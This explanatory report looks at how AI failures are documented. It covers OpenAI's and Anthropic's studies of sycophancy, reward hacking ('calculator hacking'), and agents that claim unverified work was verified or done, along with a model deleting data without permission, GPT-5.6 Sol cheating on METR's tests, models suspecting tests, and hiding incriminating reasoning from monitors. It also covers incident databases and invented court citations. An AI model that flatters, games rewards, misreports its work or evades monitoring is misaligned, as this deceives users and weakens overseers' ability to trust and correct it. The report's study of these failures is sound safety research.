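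Investigators also depend partly on the company. Uber ran the simulation of its new software, and Waymo identified the cause of its own cars' behaviour. NHTSA can check a company's account against later events by reviewing the recall. Agencies investigate only a few failures, and the public record of most others is a news story or an entry in an incident database.

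## Developers' studies of their own chatbots in use

A company that studies its own chatbot already holds the records, whereas the NTSB had to obtain its evidence from Uber. The company can search conversations, compare versions of the model and look up what each stage of training rewarded. OpenAI has used such records to explain several unintended behaviours in ChatGPT.

All of these explanations involve reward signals, which are the kinds of score that developers give a model's answers during reinforcement learning. Training makes high-scoring answers more common, so a badly chosen signal can teach the model an unwanted habit.

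### Flattery in GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. Besides flattering users, it endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the chatbot's flattery to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. The company believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

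An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that training adds up two scores for each answer, and that developers change how much each one counts:

| | Main signal | User ratings | Total, weighted 80:20 | Total, weighted 50:50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank answer | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Flattering answer | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

Neither score has changed, but training now favours the flattering answer.

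Before releasing the new version, OpenAI ran automated tests in areas such as mathematics, coding and personality, and an A/B test with a small number of users. Both generally gave good results, though the company published no scores from either. None of its release tests measured sycophancy, although some of its researchers were working on related problems. Some expert testers who talked to the model said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released the model.

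The A/B test was a weak check on flattery because it relied partly on the same kind of ratings that the new reward signal had trained the model to earn. A model that wins approval by flattering people will get good ratings in both training and the test.

By Sunday 27 April, early use had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation begins. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about a day. It also promised to:

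- add tests for sycophancy to its release process
- treat problems such as deception and personality as possible reasons to block a release, even if the A/B test looks good
- give more weight to testers' impressions
- let volunteers try some models before release
- announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI's account is convincing about what the tests missed but less certain about the cause of the flattery. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report retraining the model without the new signal to see whether the flattery disappeared. The case also only partly fits the definition of a confident error. Endorsing a false belief is a wrong answer, but excessive praise cannot be marked right or wrong against an answer key, and OpenAI did not report the model's confidence.

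### The goblin habit

Another reward signal made OpenAI's models mention goblins in metaphors. This behaviour was unintended but not an error, so an accuracy test would not have detected it. The case is still useful because OpenAI traced the habit to a particular reward.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes complaints from users that GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, was overfamiliar. Researchers checked the model for verbal tics, and a colleague who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%, which did not seem alarming at the time.

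After GPT-5.4 brought a larger increase, the researchers looked at which conversations contained the words. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one option, "Nerdy", had a system prompt that called for playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of replies but 66.7% of mentions of goblins. Mentions per reply were therefore about 78 times as common with this personality as without it ((0.667 / 0.025) / (0.333 / 0.975)).

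The system prompt could explain some of this, but not why the habit had grown from one model to the next. The researchers therefore used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare answers the model had written during training, setting those that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" against other answers to the same task. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the answers with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined.

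Training had applied this reward only when the model was using the Nerdy prompt, yet a third of all mentions came from other conversations. The researchers measured how often the words appeared at different points in training, with and without the prompt. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion, which suggests that the habit had carried over from one setting to the other. OpenAI thinks that later training then strengthened it:

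1. The reward favours playful answers, some of which mention goblins.
2. The model mentions goblins more often.
3. Developers use some of the model's answers as examples for further training.
4. The model learns the habit again from those examples, including in conversations without the Nerdy prompt.

A search of the examples used to train GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. It also found mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, which the model overused in the same way. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

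OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.4 then mentioned goblins less often. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality but still mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to discourage such mentions. This increase supports the idea that the habit had spread beyond the personality. Training two otherwise identical models, one with the reward and one without, would be a stronger test of the cause, but OpenAI did not report doing this.

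### Sums presented as searches

GPT-5.1 also had a less harmless habit, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking. It sometimes typed a calculation into its web browser and presented this as a search. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) write in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that the model had learned to use search superficially. A bug in training reportedly rewarded this, so doing a sum in the browser would have earned the reward even though there was nothing to look up.

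This is a form of reward hacking, which means earning a high score without doing what the developers wanted. The network that played pinball by nudging the table did something similar, but calculator hacking also misleads users about where an answer came from. The answer may be correct, so a test that marks only final answers would miss the problem. A grader has to compare what the model did with what it told the user.

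Calculator hacking was the most common misaligned behaviour that OpenAI measured in GPT-5.1. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues also found it in 11 of every 100,000 replies by GPT-5.2 and 35 of every 100,000 by GPT-5.4. They did not publish how confident the models were in these replies.

### Deployment Simulation

Developers usually test for failures that they have already thought of, and few would have thought of calculator hacking. In June 2026, OpenAI described a method called Deployment Simulation, which tests a new model on ordinary past conversations. It has five steps:

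1. Researchers draw a random sample of recent conversations with an existing model and remove information that identifies users. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has recorded before.
4. Another language model, the grader, checks every reply for each known kind of misbehaviour. If it flags 20 replies in 100,000, the forecast for the new model is 20 per 100,000.
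5. After release, researchers run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecasts.

Using real conversations also makes it harder for a model to recognise a test, and recognising one might change its behaviour. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with close to 100% of the conventional tests in the comparison.

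Williams and colleagues evaluated the method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, including hateful content and lying about tools, and measured the error of each forecast as a ratio:

error factor = the larger of (forecast / actual) and (actual / forecast)

If the actual rate is 10 per 100,000, forecasts of 15 and 6.7 both have an error factor of 1.5. This was the median across all the forecasts. The worst errors could be roughly ten times larger, according to OpenAI. The results for GPT-5.4 included the following rates per 100,000 replies:

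| Behaviour | Rate in the previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate | Error factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04 |
| Misrepresenting completed work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 | 1.1 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 | 1.4 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would become about three times as common. It also predicted a large fall in calculator hacking, but the rate tripled, so a developer who relied on that forecast would have thought the problem nearly solved.

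A simple alternative is to assume that a new model will misbehave as often as the last one. Over all 20 categories, the simulation did not beat this assumption on the study's main statistical measure. But it came closer to the actual rate than the assumption did in 8 of the 11 categories where that rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which are the cases where developers most need a forecast. OpenAI's existing tests use difficult prompts that have caused trouble before. For large changes in disallowed content over three releases, these tests predicted the right direction in 7 of 13 cases, and the simulation in 12.

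To find out why some forecasts were so far off, Williams and colleagues replayed users' conversations with GPT-5.4, using the same model to generate the replies. Since the model and the users' messages were the same, any large difference from the actual rates had to come from the simulation. Simulation errors accounted for most of the largest forecast errors. The researchers suspect that the main cause was a difference between the software they used to generate replies and the live version of ChatGPT. They have since addressed that difference. They estimate that with a perfect copy of ChatGPT, the largest error factor for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5.

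The evidence that the method can discover new failures is thinner. OpenAI says an audit of simulated conversations would have revealed calculator hacking before it released GPT-5.1, but the researchers ran this audit after they already knew about the behaviour. Calculator hacking was also the only new kind of misalignment they knew of in the ChatGPT conversations they studied, so they could not test the audit on any others. An audit of real conversations with GPT-5.4 found nothing new. The researchers concluded that no unknown type of misalignment occurred in more than about one reply in 35,000, assuming their audit would notice anything that appeared at least ten times.

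OpenAI does not expect the simulation to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million, but would happen dozens of times in hundreds of millions of conversations. The simulation also can't show how people will use features that the old model did not have.

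The team registered a first set of forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the model came out. It then improved the method and registered a second set on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. This prevented the researchers from fitting their forecasts to the outcome, but the main results are based on the second set, which came too late to inform the decision to release the model.

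The comparison after release, which sets this method apart from an ordinary test, has also proved difficult to repeat. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI estimated rates before release by replaying conversations with GPT-5.4. It then changed the simulation so much that it could not fairly compare those estimates with what happened, as OpenAI acknowledged in its system card for the next model, GPT-5.6. (A system card is a report on a model's abilities and risks that a developer publishes with it.)

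### Agents that report unfinished work as done

The rates that Williams and colleagues measured imply that GPT-5.4 misrepresented completed work in about one of every 390 replies. Such misrepresentations matter more when the model is an agent, which carries out a long task with tools such as a code editor and then reports back. People delegate tasks to agents to save time, so they may not check the result. Checking whether a program works also requires running it, whereas a judge can detect an invented court citation by looking it up.

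Anthropic examined 886 everyday uses of a nearly finished model by its own staff. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two configurations of the same model, reports 41 cases (4.6%) in which the model stated an unverified guess as fact, and another 16 (1.8%) in which it said work was done or verified when it was not.

In one case, an employee asked Claude to rebuild a revenue report. Claude checked the structure of the new workflow but never ran it, then told the employee it had verified the work "end-to-end". The report failed as soon as the employee ran it.

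Another employee asked Claude to watch a new software release for problems. Claude reported that everything looked healthy, but it was counting only one type of error, while about 77,000 errors of another type accumulated. In a third case, Claude described a security flaw as if it had observed the flaw in a test, when it had opened a session for the test and done nothing in it. Claude made all three reports without qualification, and a quick check would have exposed each mistake.

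The counts are rough because Anthropic used Claude to find the problems in the records, and a model may overlook the kinds of mistakes it makes itself. The company collected the cases to show where Claude fell short of human researchers, not to estimate how often other customers would encounter them.

In a controlled test, Anthropic also gave models records of coding tasks that had gone wrong, for example because the finished program failed its tests, and asked them to summarise the work. Earlier Claude models failed to mention the problems more than half the time. Mythos 5 omitted them much less often, though slightly more often than Claude Opus 4.8, a model released shortly before it. The researchers had chosen records in which the original model had misled the user, so these rates would overstate how often such omissions occur in ordinary work.

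Mythos 5 answered more questions correctly than any earlier Claude model on three of four tests of factual knowledge, but it was more likely than its predecessor, Claude Mythos Preview, to make things up when a prompt referred to something missing. On 500 such prompts, which mentioned, for example, a file that the user had not attached, Mythos 5 avoided inventing the missing material 82% of the time, compared with 94% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic suggests that both results arose because Mythos 5 is more inclined to attempt an answer than to decline. An accuracy score alone would have shown only the gain in factual knowledge, because it rewards guessing.

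It is hard to tell whether a model is mistaken or "knows" that its report is false. When someone asked Mythos 5 about an image that was not there, it described the image in detail. Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder to produce descriptions of the model's internal activity. These repeatedly indicated that the model was fabricating, but such descriptions are suggestive at best.

OpenAI reports a comparable case with GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest version of GPT-5.6. The model edited an internal research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified. When someone challenged this, the model found that the program had inserted the expected answer instead of computing it. OpenAI uses another language model as a monitor to read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The monitor concluded that the model had known the statement was false.

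In simulated ChatGPT conversations, GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented completed work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5, and it did no calculator hacking. In simulations of coding work inside OpenAI, however, it took actions that a user would strongly object to, such as deleting data without permission, more often than GPT-5.5 did. OpenAI says such actions remained rare.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra misrepresented its work a quarter as often as GPT-5.6 Sol on coding tasks selected to provoke false reports. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 of its staff's coding tasks with both models, and its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's responses and 73 of Sol's.

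Some of this improvement could be an effect of the test. Astra's chain of thought showed signs that it suspected a test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original conversations. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model showed these signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. Suspicion of a test therefore seems unlikely to explain the whole difference, although the exclusion would miss any suspicion not expressed in the chain of thought.

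In September 2026, Anthropic described Claude Mythos 5.1 as less likely than the company's earlier models to falsely claim that it had completed a task.

### What outsiders can check

These findings come mostly from the companies that sell the models. Conversations with chatbots are private, so outsiders cannot count how often a behaviour occurs in use. Even OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT leave out business customers, conversations with attached files, and users who do not let the company use their data to improve its models.

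Sheahan and Carroll of OpenAI tested whether outsiders could use public data instead. They used WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its participants received free access to ChatGPT models and agreed to have their chats published. Sheahan and Carroll had five OpenAI models write new replies in about 100,000 of these conversations and compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in private data.

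For three recent models, the estimates were wrong by a factor of about three on average. This is too imprecise to show whether a behaviour has doubled, but precise enough to separate common failures from rare ones. When given the old conversations, GPT-5.1 also did sums in its browser about as often as it had in real use. An outside group might therefore have found calculator hacking without any private data, if it could see how the model used its tools.

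WildChat was much less useful for agent behaviours, including misrepresenting completed work and lying about tools. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large for these categories as for the others. A few extreme cases probably inflate this figure, since the average error factor for all kinds of misalignment was only 3.6. This weakness is unsurprising because about two thirds of the sampled conversations contained at most two user messages, and agents work on much longer tasks. Outsiders therefore have the least information about false reports of completed work, which are among the failures users find hardest to notice.

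GPT-5 Thinking labelled the misbehaviour, including its own, in the study by Williams and colleagues. If the grader consistently misses some kind of deception, it will do so both in the simulation and after release. The forecast can then have a low error factor even though both measurements are wrong.

Sheahan and Carroll faced a similar problem when they used an OpenAI model to rank 15 models from four companies. They warned that the grader might favour other OpenAI models. A different grader produced almost the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model. Human graders or models from other companies would provide a better check.

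Graders also work best when they can read a model's chain of thought, which companies usually keep private. Without it, the average error in the WildChat test rose only from 3.6 to 4.0, but estimates of how often models concealed their uncertainty became about three times worse. Access to the chain of thought may not be enough in future, since OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write down incriminating information in its reasoning.

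Companies also decide which failures to publish. The flattery and the goblins were already known to users before OpenAI explained them, so the company had little to lose by discussing them. The cases in its system cards are better evidence of openness, because outsiders would not otherwise have known about the research draft or the deleted data. In *GPT-5.6*, the blogger thezvi concluded from that model's system card that the model had "a lying problem", but also found that the card gave less detail about alignment than Anthropic usually provides.

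Independent testers have confirmed some of these findings. METR, a research group, estimates the length of the tasks an AI model can complete, measured by how long they would take a person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in so many trials that the estimate depended on how METR counted them. Counting those trials as successes raised the estimate about tenfold, to more than 270 hours. Excluding them left so little data that the estimate was too uncertain to use, and METR declined to endorse any of the figures.

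## Incident collections and surveys

OpenAI and Anthropic could study their own models in detail, but nobody has published a comparable account of most AI failures. The public record of those failures consists of news stories, court decisions and complaints, which several projects now collect. A collection can show that a kind of failure happens, but estimating how often it happens requires a survey, which counts the failures among a known number of cases.

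### Two collections of incidents

The AI Incident Database records harms and near harms from AI systems in real use, so that developers can avoid repeating them. It is modelled on CVE, a public list of software security flaws, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). Anyone can submit a report and is encouraged to do so when in doubt. Editors accept or reject each report under a growing set of rules, because experts disagree on what counts as AI.

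Each incident has a number, a title, a date and one or more linked reports. The database contained more than 750 incidents in 2024. By mid-November 2026 its incident numbers had reached 1828, though these are labels and not an exact count.

Incident 1825 is a typical recent entry. On 9 November 2026, a self-driving bus on a passenger trial in Toyooka, Japan, swerved to avoid an oncoming vehicle and hit a stone wall. The city's notice gives the time and place, reports no injuries and lists the cause as unknown. A reader learns how the failure came to light but not how accurate the system had been, how confident it was or why it misjudged the gap. An investigation may later answer some of these questions.

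Many incidents involve people misusing AI rather than machine errors. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, sorts the 148 incidents added between May and July 2026 into ten groups. Scams, political influence campaigns, fake sexual images and other misuse of people's identities account for 76 of them, and in most of these the AI did what its user wanted. One exception, in the political group, is a report that Grok, a chatbot, had labelled a genuine video of the Israeli prime minister a deepfake.

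The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that advises on economic policy, has a much larger collection because the process is largely automated. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. An AI system then picks out the relevant events and labels them. Each entry includes the date, country, industry, people affected, type of harm and the task of the AI system involved in the event. AI also writes a summary and a paragraph explaining why the event is an "incident", which has caused harm, or a "hazard", which could plausibly cause harm.

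In November 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards, roughly ten times as many as the AI Incident Database. Some of its entries do not describe failures, so the totals do not show how many more failures it had found. Its entries for 10 November include a forecast of job losses in Germany and Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese data-centre parts. An entry from 9 November does describe an error, in which Claude deleted a law professor's lecture notes during a routine editing task. The professor later recovered them.

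### Invented court cases

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a collection of confident errors in which chatbots invent court cases. The chatbot usually supplies a name, a court and a date, so the citation looks as definite as a real one. These errors are unusually easy to prove because anyone with access to court records can check whether the case exists.

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* generally includes a decision only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. Each entry records the court, the date, who used AI, which tool they used, what was false and any penalty. The false material may be an invented case, a false quotation or a misleading account of a real case.

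The best-known entry is *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case from 2023. Two lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court and the other side questioned the citations, the lawyers asked ChatGPT for the full text, which could not verify the decisions because ChatGPT made up the text too. They submitted it as copies of the decisions, and the judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

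The collection has no accuracy figures or confidence scores. Some entries do not identify the tool, so the collection is a poor basis for comparing chatbots.

In *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, Robert (2026) put the total at 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026. Hicks (2026) reports in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most involve people representing themselves. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, the barrister Matthew Lee (2026) found a similar pattern among 100 confirmed and suspected British cases, 64% of which involved parties without separate lawyers. But he warns that this does not show which group makes more errors. That would require knowing how many filings each group made and what share were prepared with AI.

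Charlotin's count has been falling in 2026:

| Quarter of 2026 | Cases |
|---|---|
| First | 462 |
| Second | 435 |
| Third | 376 |
| Fourth, to 23 November | 117 |

Charlotin attributes the fall mainly to better AI models. But the fall may shrink as more cases are added, because cases can enter the database long after the decision. If the quarterly figures go by date of decision, there were 944 cases before 2026, 462 in the first quarter and about 225 in the second quarter up to 17 May, or roughly 1,630 in total. The database held only 1,455 on that day, so about 175 were probably added later.

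A real decline is still plausible. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If more people use AI and fewer invented citations reach the courts, either the models invent fewer citations or users check them more. Courts might also have become less inclined to comment on such errors.

Charlotin concludes that there are not that many cases, all things considered, whereas Lee still considers the problem significant. The number of cases cannot settle this disagreement, because an error enters Charlotin's database only if a user fails to correct it and includes it in a filing, and a judge then notices it and writes about it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 test by Magesh and colleagues in which AI legal research tools hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, even though they look up documents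 before answering. Because so many errors can go unrecorded, such rates are compatible with a few thousand court decisions worldwide.

### A survey of answers about news

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC first collected AI assistants' answers to questions about news and then looked for faults. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries evaluated more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages, in June and July 2025.

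The EBU and BBC found at least one significant fault in 45% of the answers. Sourcing faults, such as attributing a false claim to a broadcaster, were the most common and affected 31% of answers. ASIS, an association of security professionals, added in its report on the results that 81% had at least a minor problem.

With a sample of this size, the 45% figure has a margin of error of about two percentage points. The true margin is probably wider, because four answers to the same question are not independent. A collection of complaints has no margin of error, because nobody knows how many answers it came from.

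The average also combined very different results from the four assistants. Gemini had significant sourcing faults in 72% of its answers, and each of the others had them in less than 25%. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 17%, and Gemini gave nearly 60% of the answers with significant sourcing faults.

The 45% figure combines all kinds of fault, so it does not measure how often answers were false or confidently wrong. A correct answer with a wrong source could count, and a companion guide by the EBU and BBC lists "over-confident tone" as a separate fault. Independent graders would have made the result more convincing, because the journalists were judging how AI companies used material from organisations like their own, and the EBU (2025) was pressing regulators to act on the same issue.

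An earlier BBC study, from February 2025, found significant faults in 51% of answers. ASIS reports that this fell to 37% in the EBU study. The 37% presumably covers only the part of the EBU study comparable with the BBC's first study, because the figure for all broadcasters was 45%. In October 2025 the EBU was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. AI companies have since released new models, so the 2025 results do not measure the assistants people use in late 2026.

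### Accuracy figures that were too high

Surveys can also check accuracy figures. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) looked for research affected by data leakage. In its usual form, a model is tested on cases identical or very similar to its training cases. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* compares this to giving away the answers before an exam.

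Suppose that 300 of 1,000 test cases also appear in the training data. A model that has memorised those 300 and gets 70% of the others right will score

0.3 × 100% + 0.7 × 70% = 79%

Its accuracy on new cases is only 70%, even when they come from the same source. But with a shortcut, the score can be correct for that source and misleading only for others.

Kapoor and Narayanan found reports of leakage in 17 scientific fields, affecting 294 papers. By May 2024 their running list, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, contained 41 reviews from 30 fields that together identified leakage in 648 papers. One case was a 2020 cancer study in *Nature* that had more than 600 citations before anyone discovered the leakage.

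The list gives the number of papers each review examined, so a reader can calculate a rate for that review. It does not give a rate for science as a whole, because researchers may have chosen to examine fields where they suspected problems. Kapoor and Narayanan think the total is a vast underestimate. They write in AI Snake Oil's *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle* that systematic checks in many fields find leakage in most of the studies sampled. Medical fields make up most of the list, but Kapoor and Narayanan suspect this is because medicine checks its published work more carefully.

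Leakage weakens one of the usual pieces of evidence about a failure. When a model does badly in use after scoring well in tests, the test score may have been wrong from the start. However, leakage alone does not show what a model has learned, and most of these papers describe research models.

### The tank story

A case that nobody documents can turn into a story with several versions, as in a well-known example from machine learning. In one common version, the US Army trained a neural network to find tanks hidden among trees. It classified every test photograph correctly but did no better than chance on new ones. The researchers then realised that they had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

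Gwern Branwen's *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects dozens of versions of a story about a neural network that was meant to detect tanks but learned incidental differences between the photographs instead. Branwen found no original source for any of them. They date the event anywhere from the 1960s to the Gulf War. In some, the photographs of tanks were taken in sunny weather. In others, the network responded to the length of the shadows or to differences in how the film was developed. The failure came to light within hours in one version and during a demonstration to the military in another.

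The earliest printed version of the tank story Gwern found is in a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, who called it a legend. Hubert Dreyfus repeated the story in a book that year without calling it a legend. Jeff Kaufman, in *Detecting Tanks*, considered a widely used image collection as a possible origin but ruled it out because the 1992 version was older than the collection.

Gwern traces the tank story to a question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled in 2013. At a talk about fifty years earlier on a network that detected tanks, Fredkin had objected that the network might have learned only to tell bright from dim, because the picture with tanks was sunny and the one without was cloudy. There is no sign that anyone tested this. The talk may have concerned a project by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, who worked on finding tanks in aerial photographs in the early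 1960s. Kanal remembered the method working well. Their group's early studies had also used a processing step that removed differences in overall brightness, which would have prevented the supposed mistake.

According to this account, people who retold Fredkin's objection turned a possible flaw into a real one and added an ending. The Army had classified the project's final reports, so the researchers could not publish results that might have corrected the story. The story also makes a useful point quickly and has a comic ending, and even people who doubted it kept telling it. One of them wrote in 1998 that it might be apocryphal but that this did not really matter.

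Gwern's explanation is plausible but unproven. Fredkin was recalling a distant event and did not name the speaker. The lack of a source does not prove that no such network existed, but it is reason enough not to use the story as evidence, especially since documented cases illustrate the same problem. Thomas Dietterich, for example, has described a mistake in one of his own projects, which classified photographs of 54 kinds of insect. Students photographed the specimens in alcohol, one kind at a time, and different bubbles formed on different days. A heatmap showed that the classifier was using the bubbles and ignoring the insects.

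Even a documented case can change as people retell it. One popular example is a classifier that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. Gwern points out that Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained it to be bad in 2016 to see whether people would spot the flaw, but a later writer presented it as an accidental failure. Readers can correct this error by looking up the original paper.

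### What a collection leaves out

The number of cases in a collection depends on several things besides how often a system fails:

cases recorded = uses × failure rate × share noticed × share reported and accepted

If a system's failure rate halves while its use triples, the number of recorded cases rises by 50%, other things being equal. Differences in use also affect comparisons between companies. Between May and July 2026, the AI Incident Database added at least six incidents involving Waymo's driverless cars and two involving Zoox's. Without the distance each company's cars drove, these numbers do not show whose cars are safer.

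The share of incidents that people notice and report varies too. At least 15 of the 148 incidents added in those three months concerned Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton, the database's lead editor, had noticed reports of fake election videos there and searched for earlier cases. Atherton warns against reading such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. One person's interests can strongly affect this database. Its contributor list credits Atherton with 902 new incidents, while the next largest entry, for anonymous contributors, has 156.

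An automated collection depends more on the choices of news editors. The OECD acknowledges this in the title of its analysis, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, which tracks how coverage shifts between 14 themes. The analysis also reports that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. The denominator is AI news, not uses of AI, so the share would fall if newspapers simply wrote more about AI companies' profits.

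Collections also make it easy to find a cause in hindsight. If eight out of ten recorded crashes happened at night, darkness might seem to be the cause even if the same share of trips without a crash took place at night. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues could link missed cases of collapsed lung to the absence of a chest drain because they also had the cases that the model had caught, whereas an incident database contains only failures. Many of its reports also appear before anyone has investigated, which is why its titles often include "reportedly" or "allegedly".

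Counting events is also difficult. In November 2026 the OECD's monitor listed Australia's plan for an AI regulator as an incident, because the plan followed an OpenAI agent's breach of a government website in June. If the monitor had also recorded the breach when it happened, it would have counted the same harm twice. Merging similar entries can lead to undercounting. The AI Incident Database has two reports of delivery robots crashing into Chicago bus shelters in March 2026, but they involved different companies' robots on different days. Adding up the totals of several collections would count many cases more than once. For example, the AI Incident Database also includes court filings of the kind Charlotin tracks.

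### What one case can prove

Critics of case studies are right that a single case cannot give a failure rate, but it can refute a general claim. If a company says its cars always wait for school buses, one verified video of a car driving past disproves the claim.

Claims of reliability usually allow for some failures, so whether a failure is evidence against a claim depends on the number of uses. Suppose a company claims a failure rate of one in a million. If the claim were true, the chance of a failure within the first 100 uses would be only 0.01%, so a failure that early would be strong evidence against it. In ten million uses, at least one failure would be almost certain, so a single case would be no evidence against the claim.

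A single case is more informative when a good analysis shows that the failure was not due to chance. The software in Uber's test car discarded a pedestrian's path whenever her label changed, and every car running the same software had the same fault. The one-in-a-million figures assume independent failures, but such a fault can recur whenever the same conditions do. A case can also refute an explanation of a good score. Lapuschkin and colleagues added a website's tag to a picture of a sports car, and a classifier labelled the car a horse. Its high score on horse pictures was then no longer good evidence that it recognised horses.

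Cases also help researchers decide what to count in surveys. The EBU's journalists could look for invented sources because earlier studies had found them, and OpenAI could measure calculator hacking only after it knew what to look for. A survey with a fixed list of faults may miss a new one.

The strength of this defence depends on how well someone has documented the case. Other people need to know which system failed, what it did, and how to test the proposed cause. In the tank story, for example, nobody can name the system.
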